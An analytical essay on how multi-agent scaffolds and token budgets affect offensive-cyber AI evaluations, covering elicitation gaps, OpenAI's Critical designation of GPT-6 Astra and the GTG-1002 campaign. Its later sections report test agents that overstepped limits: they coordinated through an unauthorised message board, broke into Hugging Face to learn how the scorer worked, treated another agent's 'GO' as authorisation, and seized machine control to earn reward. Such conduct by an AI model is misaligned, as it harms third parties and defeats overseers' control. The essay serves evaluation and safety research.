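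A larger computing budget is less likely to explain the gain over older systems, at least on XBOW, where v2 made fewer model calls than its rivals. On GOAD it made more. It failed to compromise only one host there, partly because it ran out of tokens after identifying the right attack.

### One long run or several short ones

A single agent could use a team's whole budget on four fresh runs or on one longer run. On hard tasks, the single run may be the harder baseline for the team to beat.

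*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* explains why one long run and many short runs can give different results on the same total budget. The number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies fairly little from run to run. Suppose an attack nearly always takes between 8 and 12 million tokens. One run of 20 million will probably succeed, while ten runs of 2 million will all stop too early. For a task that takes 1 million tokens but depends on a lucky first idea, the ten short runs would be better.

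A team of subagents can carry out one long attack across several short contexts if the planner passes on the progress each subagent makes. If the planner passes on little and each subagent starts from nothing, the team is close to a set of short runs and will fail at a long attack. Compaction lets a single agent continue a long attack by replacing its transcript with a summary. The right baseline for a team on a long attack is therefore a single agent with compaction, rather than one that stops when its context window is full.

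Delegation does have one real advantage under an equal budget, which is that it reduces rereading, as CTFSOLVER's short runs did. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and the model reads the whole transcript at every step. It then reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens

If four subagents each take 25 of those steps with an empty context, they read

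4 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 1.3 million tokens

The team could take far more steps for the same total number of tokens, provided that the work splits cleanly and the instructions and reports are short. An agent that compacted its transcript every 25 steps would save nearly as much, so the saving isn't unique to teams. An experiment's choice of limit can still favour one design over another, because a limit on total tokens, unlike a limit on steps, penalises long transcripts.

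### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To find out what delegation or planning contributes, an experiment would have to give every design the same model, tools, reference material and starting information, and the same feedback about success. All of them would need compaction. The budget would have to include everything that the design uses, including the planner's own reasoning, the handover messages and the subagents that fail. It would then compare at least five designs:

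- one agent in a single long run
- the same agent, restarted from scratch several times
- one agent with an explicit plan
- subagents that a simple program calls in a fixed order
- subagents that a planner chooses and instructs

Comparing the last two designs would measure the effect of the planner's choices, which HPTSA's ablations could not isolate. Comparing the third with the first would measure the effect of the written plan. A team's gain could be attributed to its structure only if the team beat both of the first two designs.

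The comparison would need several token budgets, because a team might lose at 2 million tokens, where messages use much of the allowance, and win at 50 million. It would also need several models. The team's lead should shrink with each newer model on both short and long attacks if scaffolds only make up for temporary weaknesses, but hold up on long attacks if complexity barriers are lasting. The prompts would need the same amount of tuning for each combination, or a design written for an old model would seem obsolete when only its instructions were out of date. Reporting money and time would also help, since a team working in parallel may finish sooner with the same number of tokens, and cheaper subagents may lower the total cost.

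Money is not the main obstacle to comparing designs on short tasks. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% takes about 390 independent runs per design. In AISI's study with Irregular, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so testing five designs on two models would cost around $39,000. The true figure would be higher, because repeated runs on the same task resemble each other and the experiment would need many different tasks.

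Subagents and plans have most to offer in long attacks, where it is much harder to do enough runs to compare designs. With ten runs per design, as on The Last Ones, even three successes against eight would not reach the usual standard of statistical significance. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 a run, 390 runs on a network like Zero Energy would cost about $65,000 for each design and still cover only one network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

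## Assessing a model's danger when its scaffold can be improved

When evaluators test whether a model can carry out attacks, the result describes the model together with the scaffold, tools and budget they gave it. Other people can later improve the scaffold by adding subagents or a written plan, pay for more attempts, or train the model further if they have its weights (the numbers it learned in training). So evaluators have to judge how dangerous the model could be in a system that may not exist yet.

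### The gap between measured and reachable performance

Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. What their elicitation misses can be written as a difference:

gap = highest success rate someone could reach with this model − success rate in the test

Suppose a plain loop solves 30% of an evaluator's tasks, and a stranger with $1,000 could raise that to 45% by improving the scaffold. The gap is 15 points for the stranger and probably larger for a criminal group with a million dollars. It can also grow after the test, as people invent better scaffolds. Nobody can directly measure the highest score an attacker could reach. Trying a better scaffold only shows that it is at least as high as the new score.

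An evaluator who tests a model with only one scaffold can greatly underestimate what it can do. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a critical asset on 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo, but on only three with direct commands.

The gap matters much more when a model falls short of a danger threshold, because the evaluator then has to work out whether the model or the scaffold was the limit. A model that crosses the threshold in a plain loop would still be judged dangerous with a better scaffold.

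### The dynamic risk assessment study

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tried to measure part of this gap. They imagined an attacker who has an open model and eight hours of computing, costing less than $36, on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. The attacker gets no help from a stronger model or a human expert, because such help would make it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from the model itself. That may matter in law if developers are liable for foreseeable modifications.

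They argue that attack agents are unusually easy to improve in this way. A successful attack is normally obvious, so the attacker knows which attempts worked, and the potential profits justify spending a lot on computing. They tested five methods:

- **Repeated attempts:** the agent starts again from scratch.
- **Longer runs:** the agent gets more rounds of acting and reading results.
- **Prompt refinement:** after a failure, the model reads the log and writes advice for the next attempt.
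- **Self-training:** the attacker trains the model on its own successful runs.
- **Workflow refinement:** the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls each step, tests the new version on practice tasks, and uses the scores to design the next one.

The methods an attacker can use depend on the target. An attacker can try any number of times against a file copied to their own computer, but a login page that locks the account after a few failures mostly rules out repeated attempts and prompt refinement. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand on a similar target or give it a longer run.

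Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct as a single agent with 20 rounds per attempt. For the main comparison, they used 54 tasks for practice and 36 for the final test. All 90 came from InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school exercises that Turtayev and colleagues also used.

### Workflow changes compared with repetition

The main result is that the attacker could raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% within the budget. This gain is relative to a starting rate of 58%, so it is about 23 percentage points or a little more. Part of it comes from retrying, because the result compares one attempt by the original agent with several by the improved one.

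The failure counts in the paper's appendix show how large that part is. The table converts them into the average number of test tasks solved.

| Version of the agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 19.8 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 20.9 |
| Self-trained (5 passes over the data) | 1 | 19.2 |
| New workflow, second version | 1 | 22.8 |
| New workflow, ninth version | 1 | 22.6 |
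| Original | 2 | 24.5 |
| Refined prompt | 2 | 24.8 |
| Original | 10 | 29.0 |
| Refined prompt | 10 | 29.3 |

A second analysis in the paper puts the original agent's single-attempt average at 20.9 tasks instead of 19.8, so differences of about one task mean little.

With the new workflow, the agent solved three more tasks. Giving the original agent a second attempt added 3.6 (from the higher starting figure), and ten attempts added eight. On targets that allow retries, repetition was therefore at least as good as having the model redesign its scaffold. It also took less compute at first, because testing each new workflow on the practice tasks took about two GPU-hours, so the eight-hour budget covers only two or three versions. However, an attacker pays for a workflow once and can use it on every later target, while repeated attempts cost money each time. The new workflow's gain also applies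 to targets that allow only one attempt, where repetition isn't possible.

Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement as the most dangerous method. In the first ten attempts, it never led plain repetition by more than about one task, and by the tenth its lead had shrunk to 0.3 tasks. The same budget allows up to 33 plain attempts but only 15 refined ones. So I would put more weight on the finding that retries help a great deal than on the ranking.

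Self-training gave the least convincing result. The researchers trained the model on just 33 successful runs and report that the version trained for five passes consistently outperformed the original, but their failure counts for single attempts show no improvement. With ten passes, the agent got stuck repeating itself twice as often, perhaps because training on a few successes made its behaviour less varied.

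The researchers counted that kind of failure separately as "tunnel vision", which they defined as issuing the same command throughout the last five rounds. The new workflows reduced it from 0.9 tasks out of 36 to 0.2, while ten fresh attempts left 0.8 tasks unsolved for this reason. This suggests that changing the scaffold can prevent tunnel vision when retrying doesn't, though the numbers are tiny. Avoiding tunnel vision also didn't always lead to a solution, since the new workflows ran out of rounds more often than the original.

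### Newer models

The model in this study is long out of date. With one attempt per task, it solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, while ARTEMIS and CyAgent each solved nearly half with GPT-5. Longer runs hardly helped it on hard tasks. On NYU CTF Bench, raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds increased the number of solved tasks from about five to seven out of 200. Four times as many attempts failed as with the shorter limit because the model stopped writing its output in the required format.

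Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on a model from 2026. The closest study, by McFadyen and colleagues, covers longer runs and repeated attempts but not self-training or new workflows. In their main experiment, which had no attack tasks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the scaffold prompted it to refine that answer or try something substantially different. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent, to prevent endless repetition. Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks in this experiment. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

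Extra budget doesn't help every model, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit made almost no difference. So an evaluator can't tell whether a larger budget would help just from how often a model hits its limit.

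*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) works out which completed runs would still have succeeded with a lower budget, which avoids the chance variation of rerunning the agent. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but very unevenly. On a set of defensive tasks, in which the agent investigates an attack by searching logs, higher spending did not reliably improve scores. Often the agent had already missed the important clue and spent the extra money on more searches. A larger budget may therefore help attackers more than defenders, although one pair of benchmarks is weak evidence for that.

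### Which scaffolds and budgets evaluators use

To track progress over time, AISI gives each model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this understates what the model can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. To measure a model's best performance, it allows more tokens. AISI allowed Mythos Preview five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of its harder exercises, and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. It expected performance to keep improving with still larger budgets.

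The low token limit can distort the trend as well as the level. AISI found that progress over the past year was about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens. For frontier models, the larger token budget increases the time horizon sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, that equals about 13 months of model progress.

No single token budget is large enough for every task. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A test limited to 100 million tokens would therefore give little evidence about whether an agent can carry out attacks that take an expert a week. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking that a larger budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

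Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In its joint study with AISI, this cost fell as the budget grew, then rose because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. An evaluator who wants to know how cheap an attack could be can sensibly stop at the budget where this cost is lowest, but an attacker who cares about one particular target might keep paying well beyond it.

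Anthropic's earlier testing varied. In early 2025, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 30 attempts per task, according to Wei and colleagues. Later that year, it tested Sonnet 4.5 on Incalmo's networks without Incalmo's tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes expert-supervised tests that ran in Codex, the company's standard coding agent, with up to 64 subagents. OpenAI says that it also tried several scaffolds and prompts where relevant, and that other scaffolds, longer runs or further training could bring out more capability than its tests did.

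None of these evaluators publishes a numerical margin for later scaffold improvements, such as assuming that the true success rate is 20 points higher. OpenAI makes a similar adjustment in biology, where it counts a model's refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. Adjusting for better scaffolds is harder because evaluators can't count the effect of an untried scaffold the way they count refusals. AISI's curves come closest to such a margin, since they at least show whether a score was still rising when the test stopped.

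### How OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, ranks Critical above High. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Neither condition sets a required score, so deciding whether a model meets one takes judgement.

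OpenAI reached the decision in two steps. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It then said in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. This is a kind of margin, because the company acted on the possibility before confirming it.

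Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench because its models now solved nearly every task, whereas the best team of agents had solved 13% in 2025. On ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thought that memory might have inflated the score, since Astra had solved one task by recalling a different published flaw, so it built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

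The expert-supervised tests match the two conditions most closely. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, some standard research tools, web access and the goal of breaking in. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the released version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. It went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

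Irregular's external tests gave less clear results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unless the set-ups or the meaning of "hardened" differed. Irregular's tests had no internet access, while OpenAI's had web access and as many as 64 subagents, so the scaffold may explain part of the difference. OpenAI reports no comparison without subagents and doesn't say how many attempts or tokens the successful attacks took. So OpenAI's tests support the claim that Astra in Codex can carry out these attacks, but they don't show whether it needed to delegate to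 subagents.

OpenAI also doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra met. It summarizes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which closely matches the first condition. The claim of "many" systems has the least support, because the company describes only two hardened targets of its own. Still, waiting for more examples would have meant running a possibly critical model under weaker safeguards.

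### Whether evaluators need strong scaffolds

One position is that evaluators must build the best scaffold they can, or they will understate the risk. The large gains from Incalmo and PentestGPT v2 support this. More modestly, Wei and colleagues want evaluators at least to raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped.

The other position is that a plain scaffold is now enough, because new models plan and delegate by themselves. Older attack scaffolds barely improved GPT-5.2's performance, and Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack in a simple loop with compaction. Elaborate scaffolds also take time to build and tune. In August 2026, AISI's *Optimal stopping* noted that thorough tests were becoming longer and more expensive while faster releases left less time to run them. Its tool stops testing where an estimate is already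 precise, which leaves more of the budget for uncertain cases.

The evidence supports testing models with plain scaffolds much more than testing them with small token budgets. Several results suggest that newer models depend less on a purpose-built scaffold, at least on the targets tested so far. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so testing with a small budget underestimates their capabilities by more.

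What counts as a "plain" scaffold has also changed. Codex, an ordinary product, can run dozens of subagents. An evaluator who tests a model in a single loop may be using a weaker scaffold than the ones available to any customer, and a skilled attacker might build something stronger still. A reasonable minimum would be to test the model using the best agent already on sale and a budget large enough for the score to level off.

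A purpose-built scaffold is most useful on tasks that a model still fails and where success would change its classification. For a model just below the Critical threshold, these would be attacks on fully hardened targets like the ones Astra could not break into in Irregular's tests. If the model still failed on those targets with a planner, specialised tools and several fresh attempts, an evaluator would have much better grounds for classifying it below the threshold.

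## Safety questions when agents direct other agents

Tests estimate what attackers could do with a model. Since 2025, evidence has also come from real break-ins, including an espionage campaign that deliberately used subagents and several cases in which agents being tested attacked companies outside their tests. These were not controlled experiments, but they raise problems that benchmark success rates don't measure.

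### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

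The attackers' framework divided each attack into tasks for Claude subagents, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, testing stolen login details, moving between machines and extracting data. It tracked each attack's progress and worked on several targets at once. The agents wrote down what they found, so an attack could resume after an interruption or pass to another team. It isn't clear from Anthropic's description how much of the sequence the model chose and how much the attackers had programmed in advance.

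Dividing an attack into small tasks can also hide its purpose from the model that carries them out.

People kept three decisions for themselves: when to start exploiting a target, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

That figure depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The human share of the working time was at most 14% (10 minutes out of 70) and possibly less than 1%. The human share of requests would be even smaller, because the agents sent several per second at the peak. But people made most of the decisions that committed the group to an attack.

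The scale of misuse depends most on how long an agent can work without human attention. An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of agent work could in theory supervise 24 attacks at once.

In practice, the agents' errors took up some of that time. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS also produced false findings. Delegation could make such errors worse, since a false claim in one subagent's summary can be repeated as fact in the next one's instructions.

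Outsiders can check little of this account. Anthropic names no victims, publishes no logs and doesn't say how it measured tactical work. It also sees only what the attackers did with Claude, so any work they did by other means would raise the human share. The company has mixed interests, because the campaign embarrassed it but also showed what its product can do.

Even if every detail is right, the campaign doesn't establish that a few people needed subagents to attack 30 organisations. Thirty separate copies of Claude Code, each with one target, would also have let them do it.

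The attackers also depended on a service whose provider could see what they were doing. Anthropic noticed the sustained activity, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. A group that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this kind of detection. The strongest open model did well in Koyalwar's audit, so attackers may not need a commercial service for much longer.

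### Whether limits survive delegation

Suppose the owner of the practice web shop permits an attack on the shop but not on the company that processes its payments. A single agent has this limit in its instructions. A planner has to pass the limit on, because its subagents start with empty contexts. If it tells a subagent only to find where the order data goes and get access to it, the subagent may attack the payment company without knowing this is forbidden. A subagent's report can also leave out information the planner needs to respect the limit, for example if it includes a password without saying whose system the password opens.

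Even a careful planner will probably omit one of the owner's limits from a subagent's instructions eventually. If it includes a limit in 98% of its instructions, the chance that 50 instructions all include it is only 36% (0.98^50). The scaffold can prevent such omissions by copying the owner's limits word for word into every subagent's instructions.

The studies of HPTSA, D-CIPHER and ARTEMIS scored successful attacks, so their results don't show how often limits are lost when one agent instructs another. ARTEMIS checks whether a reported vulnerability is in scope, but by then a subagent may already have attacked a forbidden system.

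A different failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators had instructed the agents directly, so no planner could have left anything out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

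OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated for the same reason. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to grant it. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that had access to someone's cloud account. It noted that no other agent had objected to using the account and concluded that it was free to explore, having started to look to other agents instead of the user for its limits.

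These agents were equals, and a subagent has much more reason to obey its planner. Copying the owner's limits into the subagent's instructions may therefore not be enough. The subagent also has to understand that the planner cannot widen those limits, and refuse if the planner tries.

Better instructions can apparently help considerably. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while working on the same benchmark. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and general instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so they do not show how much the instructions alone helped. They also do not show what happens after a planner has rewritten the instructions.

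Alternatively, the scaffold can block every connection to a system outside the permitted targets, so the limit doesn't depend on any model interpreting it correctly. This fails if a permitted service provides a way around the block, and OpenAI's agents found such a service.

To test delegation directly, researchers could place a useful but forbidden system next to the permitted target. They would compare how often a single agent attacks the forbidden system with how often a planner's subagents do, both when the subagents receive the restriction word for word and when they don't. They could also have the planner order the forbidden attack and measure how often the subagents refuse.

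### What happened at Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to obtain a flag by exploiting one specified vulnerability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that its products use to block attacks so that it could measure the models' full ability.

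About 1,200 of the agents discovered they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. By July 13, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

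No person directed the attack, and OpenAI didn't know about it at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. An internal team had already seen an agent using a similar message board in late May. In June, staff traced an alert to a test whose agents were using one, but decided not to stop the test.

The attack grew out of tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

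Many agents had already worked out their flag using a shortcut. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data on Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it days earlier.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents (an agent could have several motives). The researchers did not check these labels closely, but the counts suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to be useful rather than because another agent had told them to.

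### Why this was not a planner with subagents

Nobody had designed a hierarchy among the agents, and those that gave orders had no control over the others. The incident looks like delegation because the agents gave each other work.

| | Planner with subagents | Agents on the message board |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the agents | The planner | OpenAI's evaluators |
| Initial goal | Part of the planner's task | A separate test task for each agent |
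| Starting context | The planner's instruction | The evaluators' instruction |
| Where results go | Back to the planner | To a board that every agent could read |
| Who decides what happens next | The planner | Each agent, though many accepted assignments |

Agents became coordinators because they had something to offer. The most important early coordinator joined about ten hours after the board began, with a large remaining budget, and took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task. It then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to it. It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, where one of the main coordinators was the agent that had first run code on the company's servers.

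The agents also invented rules for working together, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan, but these rules worked unevenly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Other agents complained that their requests to pause had no effect.

More surprisingly, some agents with little budget left gave up their own chance of success for the group. They volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs so that the others could learn from the result, sometimes under pressure from a coordinator. A planner can accept the loss of a subagent because both serve the same goal, but these agents had separate tasks.

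A few agents refused to take part. One concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away, and OpenAI reports that some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

The incident still matters for designs with a planner. OpenAI trains its models to delegate to a small number of subagents through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. If so, teaching a model to work with subagents may also make it more likely to cooperate with any other agent. OpenAI bases its explanation on a review of old training logs, in which serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training progressed. Training a similar model without the tool would test this explanation much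 better.

There are also reasons for caution about the investigation. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI evaluation organisation METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

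They believe the group achieved things a single agent could not have, even in a very long run. This is plausible for the experiments that ended an agent's run, since only other agents could use the results. But the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and we don't know how far the same agents would have got without the message board.

### Whether overreach needs several agents

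OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed.

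Six runs are too few for a collective of hundreds of separately launched agents like the one at OpenAI. But one run can include subagents, so the count doesn't prove that a single agent was responsible each time.

The cause also seems to have been different. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) describes a misconfigured test that should have contained only fictional targets. Mistaking a real company for part of an exercise is a different error from attacking a company known to be off limits. But Paganini also reports that the three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real, so confusion may not explain everything.

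The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't comparable to 700 agents out of 1,200, because the 1,200 includes only agents that had already found the message board. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) adds that Anthropic's review looked specifically for internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of overreach. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that disclosures from two companies don't establish an industry-wide pattern.

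OpenAI's training logs contain clearer examples of agents overreaching while working alone. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Another agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

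A single agent can overreach, but overreach spreads further in a group. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a forbidden system. If they can't communicate, an average of about one will get in. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance (1 − 0.999^1200) that at least one succeeds and all 1,200 can then use its method. Something similar happened on July 11. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, more than 90% were taking part.

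A planner could spread a discovery among its subagents just as quickly. It would also give people a single place to intervene, whereas OpenAI would have had to stop hundreds of separate runs. This helps only if someone is watching the planner or the planner stays within its own limits.

OpenAI expects attackers to build groups like this deliberately, and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies. The July group was inefficient. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13. But an attacker could avoid much of this waste by giving the agents a clear common goal.

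### Publishing attack scaffolds

Researchers who build attack agents have to decide whether to release them. Zhu and colleagues withheld HPTSA's code and prompts, while Deng and colleagues released PentestGPT v2.

The clearest benefit of releasing a scaffold is that other people can check the claims made about it. Li and colleagues did this for v2, but nobody outside the HPTSA team can do it for HPTSA. Evaluators can also use a public scaffold to avoid underestimating a model, and organisations that can't afford a professional penetration test can try the scaffold on their own systems.

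An attacker gets the same software and saves the work of building it. How much this matters depends on what the attacker could already do. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 built its own framework and relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so keeping HPTSA private would hardly have slowed it down. Less skilled attackers have more to gain, but they can already use general coding agents, which did better than most purpose-built frameworks in Peng and colleagues' comparison.

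If a published planner adds little to what is already available, it helps neither attackers nor defenders much in practice. Others can still use it to check the research, which favours release.

This argument is weaker for the programs that carry out attacks. Incalmo's programs made even small models effective, so reliable attack procedures and ready-made exploits can probably help a weak model, or an unskilled person, much more than a planner can. The case for restricting these procedures and exploits is stronger, particularly if they work against software that many organisations haven't yet updated.

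The usual practice of reporting a vulnerability to the software's developer offers little guidance on publishing a scaffold. When OpenAI found that its agents had exploited an unknown flaw in the software behind its internal service, it told the developer, who could then fix it. A scaffold exploits weaknesses in many products, so no single developer can fix them all. Delaying publication would help only if defenders used the time to test their own systems, and a mistaken release can't be undone.

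The HPTSA paper describes its system well enough for a skilled engineer to build something similar, so withholding the system itself is also less of a barrier than it seems. Withholding it mainly stops people without that skill and researchers who want to repeat the exact experiment.

Researchers could instead publish the grading records with the attack steps removed, and give the full code to evaluators they trust. HPTSA's models and targets are now old, so releasing its records would probably help attackers very little. It would also let outsiders check the grading.
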